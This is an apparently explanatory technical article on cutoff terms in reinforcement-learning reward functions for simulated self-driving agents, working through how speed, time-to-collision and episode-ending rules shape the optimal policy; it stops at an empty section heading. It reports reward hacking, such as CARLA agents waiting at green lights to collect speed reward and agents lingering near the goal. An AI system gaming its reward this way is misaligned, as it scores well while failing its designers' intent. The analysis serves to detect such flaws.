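# Threshold terms in reinforcement learning rewards for autonomous driving, and how agents exploit them

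## What a driving reward is and what its threshold terms do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers use this method to train driving agents, which are programs that steer, accelerate and brake a car, usually in a simulator. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and engineers mostly write it by hand for driving tasks. These rules contain many fixed limits, such as a speed above which a penalty starts or a distance from the lane centre at which the drive ends. A threshold term is a part of the reward whose value or slope changes abruptly when a measured quantity crosses a fixed number, called the cutoff. The agent learns only from the rule as written, so the position and form of a cutoff can determine how the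 car drives.

### How an agent learns from a reward

Training runs in short time steps, often a tenth of a second long. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the scene that may include the car's speed, the road layout, nearby vehicles or camera images. It picks an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle or brake value. The simulator then advances the world by one step and returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one drive, which ends when the car arrives, time runs out, or a termination condition such as a collision occurs.

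What the agent learns to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards in the episode. Most training setups discount later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained its driving agent in the simulator CARLA with $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second. At these settings, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its value, and a reward one minute away for about 0.2%. A bonus of 100 for reaching the destination is therefore worth roughly a quarter of a point to an agent that still has a minute to drive.

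Many of the algorithms in use also train a second network, the critic, which estimates the return $V(s)$ that the agent can still expect from state $s$. The simplest learning signal then compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If $A$ is positive, training makes the chosen action more likely in that state. Suppose the critic expects 40 from here, the step earns 1, and the critic expects 41 from the next state: $A = 1 + 0.99 \times 41 - 40 = 1.59$, and the agent will do more of the same. Now suppose the step is a collision that ends the episode with a terminal penalty of 10. No future return remains, so $A = -10 - 40 = -50$. Four fifths of that loss comes from the end of the episode and only one fifth from the penalty.

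Three simulators recur in this literature. CARLA is an open-source simulator of towns and highways with configurable traffic, weather and sensors. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use it. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a planning benchmark with its own simulator and 1,500 hours of human driving from four cities. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presented a simulator that starts its episodes from recorded nine-second traffic scenes and runs entirely on the kind of processors used to train neural networks.

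### The usual form: a weighted sum

Driving has several aims at once, and the reward has to squeeze them into one number. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms they found into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The common way to combine them is a sum with a weight $w$ for each:

$$r = w_s\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_p\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_c\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_t\, r_{\text{rules}}$$

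Suppose a car is braking at 3 m/s² while travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) where the limit is 50 km/h, 20 m behind a vehicle moving at 10 m/s. In one step of 0.1 s, the car covers 1.5 m. The reward adds 1 per metre of progress, and subtracts 0.1 per m/s² of braking and 0.5 per m/s over the limit. The safety term is zero unless the car hits something. The reward for this step is $1.5 - 0.3 - 0.55 = 0.65$.

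The weights determine whether speeding increases the reward. When the car is over the limit, another 1 m/s adds 0.1 per step for progress and subtracts 0.5 as a penalty, so speeding lowers the reward. With a speeding weight below 0.1, speeding would increase the reward, and nothing in the formula would look wrong. Abouelazm and colleagues complain that designers have no intuitive guideline for choosing such weights, and that the right values may change with the manoeuvre.

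### The quantities that get cutoffs

The table gives the definition of each usual measured quantity and its value for the same scene. In the formulas, $v$ is the agent's speed, $d$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, and $s$ is the distance driven along the route.

| Quantity | Formula | In the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over the limit | $v - v_{\text{limit}}$ | 15 − 13.9 = 1.1 m/s |
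| Time-to-collision (TTC) | $d / (v - v_{\text{lead}})$ if the gap is closing, otherwise infinite | 20 / (15 − 10) = 4 s |
| Time headway | $d / v$ | 20 / 15 = 1.3 s |
| Lateral offset, on a straight lane of width $w$ | $\lvert m - w/2 \rvert$, with $m$ the distance from the left marking to the car's centre | in a 3.5 m lane with $m$ = 2.15 m: 0.4 m |
| Acceleration | $(v_t - v_{t-1}) / \Delta t$ | (15.0 − 15.3) / 0.1 = −3 m/s² |
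| Progress | $s_t - s_{t-1}$ | 1.5 m, or 0.15% of a 1 km route |

TTC and headway look similar but measure different things. If both vehicles drive at 15 m/s with a gap of 2 m, the gap is not closing, so TTC is infinite and any TTC penalty is zero. Yet the headway is only 0.13 s, and the follower cannot react in time if the leader brakes. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) objects more generally that TTC does not measure risk when the follower is not yet faster than the leader, which is a large share of car-following. Abouelazm and colleagues nevertheless prefer TTC for rewards because a small TTC always requires an immediate response, while a small headway may be harmless. Both points are correct, but a reward that uses TTC alone does not penalize close following at equal speed.

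A progress term that rewards distance travelled or speed gives a car as much reward for driving away from its goal as for driving towards it. Measuring progress $s$ along the planned route prevents this. Waymax also divides the agent's progress by that of the human driver in the recording, so the ratio exceeds 1 when the agent gets further than the human did.

### Six shapes of threshold term

Below, $x$ is the measured quantity, $c$ is the cutoff and $k$ is a positive constant. The inequalities reverse for quantities that are dangerous when small, especially TTC.

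A step is a fixed penalty beyond the cutoff:

$$r = -k \ \text{ if } x > c, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

With a cutoff at 50 km/h, driving at 51 costs exactly as much as driving at 90. A hinge starts from zero at the cutoff and grows:

$$r = -k \max(0,\ x - c)$$

Now the penalty is very small at 51 km/h and forty times as large at 90 km/h. The slope changes at the cutoff, but the value does not jump. A hinge can also add reward instead of subtracting it, as in *LA-RL* (2025), where the speed reward begins to grow only above a threshold speed.

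Some published terms combine a step with a graded penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a TTC penalty that is zero above a critical threshold and either a constant or the inverse of TTC below it. The constant version is a plain step. The inverse version is graded below the threshold but also has a step, which is easy to miss. With a threshold of 2 s, the penalty jumps from 0 to 0.5 as TTC drops below 2 s, then increases as TTC keeps falling.

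A cap pays up to the cutoff and nothing more beyond it:

$$r = k \min(x,\ c)$$

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) caps progress in this way at the distance a car covers at the speed limit. A cap removes the reward for further progress but doesn't penalize it, so another part of the reward has to discourage speeding.

A peak has a favourite value and falls off on both sides, over a width $b$:

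$$r = 1 - \lvert x - c \rvert / b$$

The speed term in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has this form, with the desired speed as both $c$ and $b$, so a parked car and a car at twice the desired speed both earn zero. Not every peak is a threshold term. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) rewards lane-keeping with $\exp(-1.5\,x^2)$, where $x$ is the lateral offset in metres. This curve falls from 1 at the centre to 0.69 half a metre away and has no corner.

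In a gate, one condition switches other rewards off:

$$r = g \cdot r_{\text{other}}, \qquad g = 1 \ \text{ if } x \le c, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

A partial gate uses a value between 0 and 1 instead of 0. Jaeger and colleagues build nearly their whole reward from gates. They multiply the share of the route driven in each step by a set of factors, one of which drops to 0 when the car is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. A gate can also switch between reward functions, as in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), where the passenger's request for fast driving, comfort or a stop determines which one applies.

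When a violation multiplies the progress reward by 0, the agent loses only the progress reward it would have earned at that step. A stationary car earns none, so the factor has no effect. Jaeger and colleagues account for this by letting a factor apply for many steps after the violation, so a violation at standstill still reduces the reward once the car drives on.

The last shape is the termination cutoff. When $x$ passes $c$, the agent receives the terminal penalty $-P$ and the episode ends. The agent also loses the return it would otherwise have collected, so the total loss varies by state even when $P$ is constant. Collisions are the obvious example, and standstill is another. The papers that Delavari and colleagues surveyed commonly end an episode after the car has failed to move for 30 to 60 seconds or longer.

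### Why designers use cutoffs

Driving rewards use thresholds partly because traffic law does. Speed limits are cutoffs, and according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), regulators in several countries use time headway both for recommendations and as a threshold for fines. Cutoffs are also easy to read, and anyone can check "no penalty up to 50 km/h" against the road sign without training an agent. Some quantities are of little use in a reward without a cutoff. For example, someone has to decide which time-to-collision (TTC) values are dangerous before a reward can use a TTC of 2.7 s.

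Designers also add terms to speed up learning. An untrained agent drives almost at random and seldom reaches its destination, and discounting makes a distant bonus count for little. Reward shaping addresses this by giving extra reward for behaviour that designers expect to lead to good driving, such as keeping near the lane centre. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they examined. Anywhere on the slope of a hinge or a peak, changes in reward show the agent which way to move, whereas a step gives no guidance until the agent happens to cross it.

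In experiments by Jaeger and colleagues, such guidance helped a weak training setup but held back a stronger one. They compared their sparse reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA agent whose reward adds up terms for the desired speed, position and heading. They measured the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. With 256 samples per learning update, the Roach reward scored 34 and the sparse reward 21. With 1,024 samples, the Roach reward scored 2 and the sparse reward 38, because the agent trained with the Roach reward got stuck in not driving on many routes.

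### Scoring well and driving badly

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designer wanted. It differs from an ordinary failure to learn, which produces a low return. Jaeger and colleagues saw a clear case in CARLA with the Roach reward. A car standing at a red light earned the full speed reward at every step, because the correct speed there was zero. Red phases were long and green ones short, and some agents learned to stay still when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Most of them stopped doing this later in training, though they still slowed down when approaching green lights.

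That behaviour appeared in a simulator. Other cases are inferred only from the reward formula, and a trained agent may not behave as the formula predicts. Jaeger and colleagues also discuss a reward, from work by Lu and colleagues, that penalises collisions and leaving the road but gives no reward for progress. In traffic that reacts to the agent, the best policy under this reward is never to move. The agent trained on it still drove, because its training also included imitation of recorded drivers and because the other cars, which replayed recorded driving, would hit a stationary car.

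The first step in writing or judging a reward is to list every cutoff and its unit, along with the termination conditions, the discount factor and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues treat a gap in that description as a warning sign. The next step is to calculate where the highest-scoring behaviour falls for each cutoff. Often it is a boundary optimum, exactly at the cutoff or just inside it. Because terms interact, the reward then needs testing on whole drives, before and after training. It also needs a separate check for stalling, where the agent stands still because that scores better than driving on. These checks come before deciding whether to repair individual terms or replace the weighted sum with a priority ordering of rules.

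## Listing every cutoff in a published reward

Papers usually give a driving reward as a formula with a short explanation of each term. The step length, discount factor and rules for ending an episode often appear elsewhere in the paper, and some papers omit them. Any of these places can contain a cutoff, so the list has to draw on all of them.

### What goes on the list

1. Write every term as a formula, with its weight and the unit of each measured quantity. Mark every number at which the value or the slope changes, including the limits in any minimum, maximum or clipping operation.
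2. Note whether the agent receives the term at every time step or once per event.
3. Note the length of a time step, and for how many steps the agent holds one action.
4. Note the discount factor and convert it to seconds.
5. List every condition that ends the episode, its value, and the reward at that moment. Include the time limit.
6. List the limits that the simulator imposes, such as a range of allowed speeds, and any weights that vary during training.

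When a reward's formula and its description disagree, the agent learns from the formula. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained agents by self-play, in which copies of one program drive all the cars. They describe a time penalty that discourages stalling, but in their formula it applies only while speed or acceleration differs from zero, so a parked car receives no penalty. The penalty is tiny, and other terms still reward driving, but anyone listing the cutoffs from the description would record this term's effect backwards.

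Step length matters when comparing rewards across papers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their agent earns up to 0.00025 for each 0.1 s step in which it moves along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more. Rowe and colleagues use a similar term whose weight for the finished agent is 0.0025, ten times as large, but they multiply it by the step length, so both terms come to 0.0025 per second.

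Discount factors need the same conversion. At 0.99, a reward loses half its value after 69 steps. Several agents in the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely use this discount factor, but their steps differ in length. For them, 69 steps last 2.3 seconds in a racing game with 33 ms steps, 6.9 seconds at the 0.1 s steps common in CARLA, 28 seconds for an agent that decides every 0.4 s, and more than two minutes for a lane-changing agent with 2 s steps.

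### Why endings and time limits count as cutoffs

A rule that ends the episode when the car is 2 m off its route is a cutoff on lateral offset, even if it carries no penalty. In the CARLA reward of Chen et al. (2019), as Knox and colleagues reconstructed it, a car at 5 m/s receives a reward of 4.9 per step of 0.1 s. If it goes more than 2 m from the route, it receives a penalty of 1 and the episode ends. The penalty is about a fifth of the reward for a single step, but ending the episode with ten seconds of driving left removes about 490 in reward before discounting.

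Time limits can hide a speed requirement. In three of the ten papers, including the one that introduced CARLA, the time limit is the time a car needs to cover the route at 10 km/h, so the car must average at least that speed to finish in time.

How much a timeout penalizes the agent depends on whether the learning algorithm treats it as a real ending. If it does, the agent loses the expected future return, just as after a collision. Sisask and colleagues avoid this by adding the critic's estimate for the final state, although their episodes last only 20 to 40 seconds. Knox and colleagues suspect that most authors also avoid treating timeouts as real endings, but they could seldom confirm it. One of the ten papers they reviewed excludes drives that reach its 120-second limit from the critic's training, which makes the critic overestimate returns somewhat.

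Some rules work like endings without appearing under that name:

- Selim and colleagues train on recorded drives, so there is no simulated episode to end. But if a planned trajectory of 3.2 seconds contains a collision, or leaves the drivable area by more than 0.5 m, it scores −5 in total and the calculation ignores everything after it.
- Rowe and colleagues stop a car where it is after a collision, a road departure or a red-light violation. It stays in the scene as an obstacle and can no longer reach its goal.
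- Sisask and colleagues draw each agent's collision weight at random between 0 and 1. A collision with another vehicle ends the drive only if that weight is at least 0.5, so about half of the agents can drive on after a crash.

### Cutoffs in eight rewards

The first three rows below come from the appendix of Knox and colleagues and document rewards from 2019 and 2020. The others date from 2025 and 2026. One is from *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* by Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), who trained an agent in Town07, one of CARLA's maps. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

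| Reward | Speed, acceleration and TTC | Position and heading | Endings and time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen et al., 2019 | Speed reward peaks at 5 m/s, negative above 10 m/s | Penalty beyond 2 m from the route | Beyond 2 m from the route; collision; goal; 50 s |
| Min et al., 2019 | Reward rises from 0 at 40 km/h to 1 at 80 km/h, the limits of the allowed range | None | Collision; end of the track; no time limit |
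| Toromanoff et al., 2020 | Peak at a desired speed of at most 40 km/h | Distance penalty reaches its maximum at 2 m; heading penalty at 10°, or 25° in turns | Beyond 2 m from the path; collision; red light; standstill with no obstacle or red light to justify it |
| *LA-RL* | Speed reward is zero at 20 m/s and 1 at 30 m/s; no TTC cutoff | Whole reward is zero outside the drivable area | Test drives of 30 or 60 s |
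| Delavari and colleagues, Town07 | 1 and 25 km/h | 1.5 m from the lane centre; heading error of 0.2 | 10 s below 1 km/h; collision; within 2 m of the goal; 600 s; others below |
| Sisask and colleagues | Reward from 2.5 m/s; penalty above 3 m/s² | Lane-centre term only below 60° heading error; waypoint radius of 1 to 3 m | Collision, if its weight is at least 0.5; 20, 30 or 40 s |
| Rowe and colleagues | Reward above 2.5 m/s; penalties above 3 m/s² and above a jerk of 5 m/s³ | Lane-centre term only below 60°; goal radius of 2 to 12 m | Car halts after a violation; about 20 s |
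| Selim and colleagues | TTC penalty at 0.95 s; TTC factor varies between 0.5 and 3 s; speed tolerance of 0.5 m/s | Soft limit 0.3 m outside the drivable area; direction tolerance of 20° | Collision or more than 0.5 m outside the drivable area |

Several of these cutoffs are easy to miss. Toromanoff et al. multiply the heading error in degrees by −1/10 and clip the result at −1, so the penalty stops growing at 10°, although that number doesn't appear in the formula. Selim et al. use three time-to-collision (TTC) cutoffs. The progress reward shrinks as TTC falls from 3 to 0.5 s, and a separate penalty starts at 0.95 s.

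Rowe and colleagues also penalise speeding, but they set the cutoff at the human driver's top speed in the recording plus 1 to 5 m/s, regardless of the legal limit. If the human's top speed was 8 m/s, the cutoff lies between 9 and 13 m/s.

LA-RL describes a speed reward with a hinge at 20 m/s, but the printed formula is a straight line that gives −0.5 at 15 m/s. The two versions treat slow driving differently, and only the code can show which one the agent learned from. The time-to-collision (TTC) penalty is 0.2 divided by TTC, with no cutoff. The drivable-area gate multiplies the penalties as well as the rewards, so as printed, a car whose penalties exceed its rewards would raise its score to zero by leaving the road.

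The Tartu reward and Rowe and colleagues' reward share the cutoffs 2.5 m/s, 3 m/s² and 60° because both teams adapted the reward of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that these values are good.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

Researchers can also train on a benchmark's score, in which case they adopt its cutoffs. NAVSIM, a benchmark related to nuPlan, scores planned trajectories in recorded scenes. Both benchmarks multiply a set of factors by a weighted average, and NAVSIM also has an extended version of its score.

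| Item | nuPlan | NAVSIM | NAVSIM, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | factor 0, ½ or 1 | factor 0, ½ or 1 | factor 0, ½ or 1 |
| Drivable area | factor 0 or 1 | factor 0 or 1 | factor 0 or 1 |
| Driving direction | factor 0, ½ or 1 | – | factor 0, ½ or 1 |
| Traffic lights | – | – | factor 0 or 1 |
| Making progress | factor 0 or 1 | – | – |
| TTC within bound | weight 5, 0 or 1 | weight 5, 0 or 1 | weight 5, 0 or 1 |
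| Amount of progress | weight 5, graded | weight 5, graded | weight 5, graded |
| Speed limit | weight 4, graded | – | – |
| Comfort | weight 2, 0 or 1 | weight 2, 0 or 1 | two terms, weight 2 each, 0 or 1 |
| Lane keeping | – | – | weight 2, 0 or 1 |

Every "0 or 1" entry is a step. In the original NAVSIM score, the weights add up to 12, so a trajectory that just misses the TTC bound loses 5/12 of the average, as much as it would lose by making no progress. In the other two scores, the weights add up to 16 and the loss is 5/16. A table of weights like this one doesn't include the bound, so an engineer has to look it up in the benchmark's code or configuration.

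The extended score also has a gate that drops the penalty for a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one, for example when both the human and the agent had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, documents its own implementation of this score, which uses a cutoff of 10⁻⁹ to determine whether the human's result counts as zero. If an agent is trained on such a score, its penalty for the same manoeuvre depends on who drove in the recording.

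### How common each kind of term is

The review by Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator*, sorts its roughly 100 papers by reward term and by ending. Counting the papers it cites in each category gives these numbers:

| Reward term | Papers | Episode ending | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 72 | Collision | 58 |
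| Speed control | 59 | Goal reached | 38 |
| Deviation from lane or path | 38 | Deviation from lane or path | 29 |
| Heading | 31 | Time limit | 28 |
| Goal | 26 | Maximum number of steps | 13 |
| Steering cost | 21 | No movement | 11 |
| Speed penalty | 13 | Traffic violation | 8 |
| TTC | 2 | Opposite direction | 2 |

These are counts of terms, and not all of the terms have a cutoff. A speed term may be a smooth curve or a step, and the "speed penalty" category includes penalties for not moving. The episode endings are firmer evidence of cutoffs, because each needs a condition that is either met or not. Delavari and colleagues give typical values of 2 to 3 m for deviation and examples of time limits from 8 to 300 seconds.

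Of the papers, 41 limit the time or the number of steps, but only four have a reward term for running out of time, so most of the reward formulas don't show the time limit. Few rewards use time to collision (TTC). Most of these agents learn about danger from the collision itself or from other terms, such as distance to obstacles, but the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores give TTC and progress equal weight.

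### What papers leave out

Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully specified the reward, the discount factor, how episodes end and the step length. For the other nine, they had to ask the authors, which is how they learned of the 2 m lane limit in Chen et al.'s reward. Even after asking, they could not convert Min et al.'s discount factor to seconds, because the paper's first author did not know how many simulated seconds one frame lasted. The original CARLA paper's first author suspected that the discount factor was 0.99 but was not certain.

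Knox and colleagues did not test whether such gaps correlate with faulty rewards. The gaps more certainly cause problems for people trying to reproduce a system. Sisask and colleagues wanted to follow Gigaflow, but found conflicting statements in its paper about the reward at stop lines. They gave no penalty there and could not be sure that this matched Gigaflow.

A full description can be short. Rowe and colleagues fit most of theirs into two tables. One lists each term's formula, the range of its weight during training, and the weight's final setting. The other lists the discount factor, step length and episode length.

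### One reward, marked up

The Town07 reward of Delavari and colleagues is a good exercise because it has many cutoffs and simple formulas. For each term, the last column lists something that matters for driving but that the term does not measure.

| Cutoff and effect | Shape | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h: +10 up to here, then −2 for each km/h above | Step, then hinge | The local speed limit |
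| 1 km/h: +10 from here up | Step | Speed within the band; 1 and 25 km/h earn the same |
| 10 s below 1 km/h: −50 and the episode ends | Termination cutoff, after a penalty that grows by 2 each second | The reason for standing, such as a red light |
| 1.5 m from the lane centre: 40 per metre inside, 0 outside | Hinge | How far outside the car is |
| Heading error of 0.2: reward inside, 0 outside | Hinge | Direction beyond the cutoff; sideways and backwards earn the same |
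| Lane marking: −0.25 per crossing | Step | Time spent across the marking |
| Starting distance from the goal: up to +60 when closer, 0 when farther away | Hinge | How far the car has gone the wrong way |
| Within 2 m of the goal: +200 and the episode ends | Termination cutoff | Speed on arrival |
| Collision: −50 and the episode ends | Termination cutoff | Impact speed and what the car hit |
| More than 500 steps without getting closer, after moving away from the goal | Termination cutoff | Whether the road required a detour |
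| 600 s | Termination cutoff | Distance left to drive |

Writing the list exposes some gaps in the paper. The method section says that excessive offset and excessive speed also end an episode, but the setup section gives no value for either. It also gives no step length, so the duration of 500 steps is unknown. The heading error cutoff of 0.2 has no unit. If the reward divides angles by π, as the agent's input does, the cutoff is 36°. The lane-crossing formula uses the total number of crossings. If that total runs over the whole episode and the reward subtracts it at every step, one crossing lowers the reward by 0.25 at each remaining step, not just once.

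The second item of the procedure, whether a term applies per step or per event, matters most here. The progress term rewards the share of the distance covered so far at every step. Near the goal, a centred car with the right heading receives about 150 per step: almost 60 for progress, 60 for lane position, 20 for heading and 10 for speed. Arriving adds 200 once and ends the episode. By the formula, each step of delay therefore adds about 150 and only postpones the 200. The collision penalty of 50 is a third of the reward for one such step.

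The test results are consistent with this calculation. On routes with one turn, the agent with the highest average reward, 53,974, reached the goal in 25% of drives. Another agent averaged 50,942 and reached it in 70%. These results do not prove that cars lingered near the goal, since a car that drives slowly for a long time and then crashes can also collect a large total reward.

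## Speed and time-to-collision cutoffs: where the best policy ends up

With the cutoffs listed, an engineer can work out which behaviour earns the most reward at each one. For speed and time-to-collision (TTC), most of this takes only a few lines of algebra. The answer depends on the shape of the penalty, how steadily the agent drives, and whether the drive ends after a fixed time or a fixed distance.

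The speed calculations below use the same example. A car that can reach 70 km/h drives on an empty road with a 50 km/h limit. The agent earns $v/50$ per step, where $v$ is the car's speed in km/h, so driving at 50 km/h earns 1. The drive lasts a fixed number of steps, so the best speed is the one with the highest reward per step.

### The best speed for each penalty shape

The first case is a step penalty, which lowers the reward by $p$ whenever $v > 50$. The reward rises with speed up to the limit, so the best legal speed is exactly 50, which earns 1. Above the limit, the penalty does not grow with speed, so an agent that speeds at all should drive at 70 and earn $1.4 - p$. Speeding is therefore optimal if $p$ is below 0.4. With a penalty of 0.3, driving at 70 earns 1.1 and is best. With a penalty of 0.5, it earns only 0.9, and driving at exactly 50 is best. No speed between 50 and 70 is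 ever optimal. At $p = 0.3$, for example, driving at 55 earns 0.8, less than driving at 50 or 70.

The 0.4 comes from the car's top speed, not from any measure of danger. With the same reward, a car that can reach 130 km/h needs a penalty above 1.6 to keep it at the speed limit.

A hinge penalty avoids that dependence. It subtracts $k(v-50)/50$ above the limit, so each extra km/h adds 1/50 in speed reward and subtracts $k/50$ in penalty. The agent should drive at 70 if $k$ is below 1 and at exactly 50 if $k$ is above 1. At $k = 1$, all speeds from 50 to 70 are equally good.

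With a quadratic penalty the optimum moves gradually. The reward above the limit is

$$r(v) = \frac{v}{50} - k\left(\frac{v-50}{50}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v - 50 = \frac{50}{2k}$$

At $k = 5$ the best speed is 55 km/h. A larger $k$ brings the best speed closer to the limit but never all the way down to it, because the penalty has zero slope at the limit and driving a fraction of a km/h over adds almost no penalty.

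| Penalty | Best speed | Reward per step there |
|---|---|---|
| Step, 0.3 | 70 | 1.10 |
| Step, 0.5 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Hinge, $k$ = 0.9 | 70 | 1.04 |
| Hinge, $k$ = 1.1 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic, $k$ = 1 | 70 | 1.24 |
| Quadratic, $k$ = 5 | 55 | 1.05 |
| Quadratic, $k$ = 25 | 51 | 1.01 |

Graded penalties matter most in practice. Abouelazm and colleagues found no publication in their review that strictly enforced speed limits; the penalties grew with how far the vehicle exceeded the limit. Analysis of such a reward should start by comparing the slope of the penalty just above the limit with the slope of whatever rewards speed.

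Two published designs change the comparison by taking away the reward for going faster. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, an agent in the traffic simulator SUMO earns $3v/v_{\text{limit}}$ up to the limit. Above the limit, a fixed penalty replaces this reward, so the agent loses the full 3 and any positive penalty makes the limit the best speed. The "comfort" mode halves the maximum speed reward to 1.5 but keeps its shape, so the limit is the best speed on an empty road in both modes. Selim and colleagues cap the progress reward and allow a speed tolerance, so the agent neither gains nor loses by going faster between the limit and 1.8 km/h above it.

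### What noise does to the optimum

No agent holds a speed perfectly, and training makes this worse because the algorithm deliberately tries random variations of each action. Suppose the agent aims at a speed $m$, and its actual speed scatters around $m$ in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under the step penalty, the expected reward per step is

$$\frac{m}{50} - p \cdot P(v > 50)$$

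Aiming 1 km/h higher adds 1/50 but makes violations more frequent. The two effects balance when

$$\varphi(x) = \frac{\sigma}{50\,p}, \qquad x = \frac{50 - m}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $x$ is the safety margin in standard deviations. With $p = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ km/h, the right side is 0.04, which gives $x = 2.14$. The best target is thus about 2.1 km/h below the limit.

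| Standard deviation | Best target, step penalty 0.5 | Share of steps above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 km/h | 0.6 km/h below the limit | 0.3% |
| 1 km/h | 2.1 km/h below | 1.6% |
| 2 km/h | 3.6 km/h below | 3.7% |
| 3 km/h | 70 km/h | practically all |

As the agent's control improves, its target speed moves closer to the limit. An agent cruising at 48 km/h leaves a margin because it can't hold its speed steady, so the margin isn't evidence of caution. Raising the penalty tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, only moves the target at $\sigma = 1$ from 2.1 to 3.0 km/h below the limit.

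The last row of the table shows that a very unsteady agent earns more by breaking the speed limit. The less steady its speed, the further below the limit it has to drive to avoid the penalty. Above a standard deviation of about 2.3 km/h, the best legal target speed earns less than 0.9 per step, which is what the agent gets by driving at 70 km/h and taking the penalty at every step. A penalty that controls a well-trained agent can therefore fail early in training, when the agent's speed is still unsteady.

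With the hinge penalty, an agent at the best target speed is above the limit in $1/k$ of all steps. For $k = 2$, the best target is exactly 50, and the agent speeds half the time. For $k = 1.1$, which keeps a perfectly steady agent at 50, a noisy agent does best by aiming above 50 and speeds in 91% of steps. Reducing this share to the 1.6% found with the step penalty would require a $k$ of about 60.

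The closest measured case comes from simulated racing, where the limit is tyre friction rather than speed. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared agents whose reward penalised constraint violations with an agent that used action mapping, a method that does not rely on such a penalty. The action-mapping agent got closer to the friction limit in every corner. It also steered and braked more smoothly, while a penalised agent with the same algorithm gave rapidly changing commands in three corners. The paper says the penalty kept agents further from the limit by making their policies conservative. The noise calculation suggests that rough control could also have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects because the penalty and the smoothness of control changed together.

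Coarse actions have a similar effect to noise. The SUMO agent changes its speed by whole metres per second, once per second. Starting from standstill, it can reach 13 m/s (46.8 km/h) or 14 m/s (50.4 km/h) but nothing in between, so its best speed under a 50 km/h limit is 46.8 km/h. An evaluator who knew only the speed reward might look for a cluster of speeds at 50 km/h and find none.

### Fixed time or fixed distance

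So far the drive has lasted a fixed time. Many driving tasks instead end when the car completes a route, and then the same speed reward behaves differently. A faster car earns more per step but has fewer steps in which to earn it. On a route of length $D$ with steps of length $\Delta t$, a constant speed $v$ gives

$$\frac{D}{v\,\Delta t} \cdot \frac{v}{50} = \frac{D}{50\,\Delta t}$$

Without discounting, a per-step reward proportional to speed depends only on the distance driven, because a slower car earns less per step but takes more steps to finish a fixed route. For example, if the reward is speed divided by 50 km/h, a 1 km route with 0.1 s steps earns a total of 720 at 25, 50 or 70 km/h.

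Discounting or a time limit makes speed worthwhile again. The table gives the return at a constant speed, with and without the step penalty of 0.3 that proved too weak earlier.

| Drive | 50 km/h | 70 km/h, no penalty | 70 km/h, penalty 0.3 | Best with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km, no discounting | 720 | 720 | 566 | Any speed up to 50 |
| 1 km, discount factor 0.999 | 513 | 563 | 442 | 50 |
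| 1 km, discount factor 0.99 | 100 | 139 | 109 | 70 |
| 1 km, no discounting, 60 s limit | 600 | 720 | 566 | 50 |
| 60 s, no discounting | 600 | 840 | 660 | 70 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, almost all of the discounted return comes from the first half minute, long before the end of the route. The agent then faces nearly the same choice as in a drive of fixed duration, and driving at 70 is again the best policy. At 0.999, the same penalty is enough to prevent speeding. Two teams could therefore publish the same reward formula but train one car that obeys the limit and one that speeds, because they used different discount factors.

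The 60 s time limit requires an average of 60 km/h, so a car that keeps to the speed limit cannot finish in time. Without a penalty, every speed from 60 to 70 km/h earns the full 720, and 50 km/h earns 600.

Subtracting a constant from the speed reward also favors faster driving. Knox and colleagues document this in the reward of Min et al., which is $(v-40)/40$ per step on a track of fixed length with no time limit. The subtraction acts as a penalty of 1 per step. Even without discounting, driving the track at 60 km/h would earn only two thirds of the total reward earned at 80 km/h. On a clear road, the optimal speed is therefore 80 km/h, the maximum the simulator allows.

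### Speeds in published rewards and trained agents

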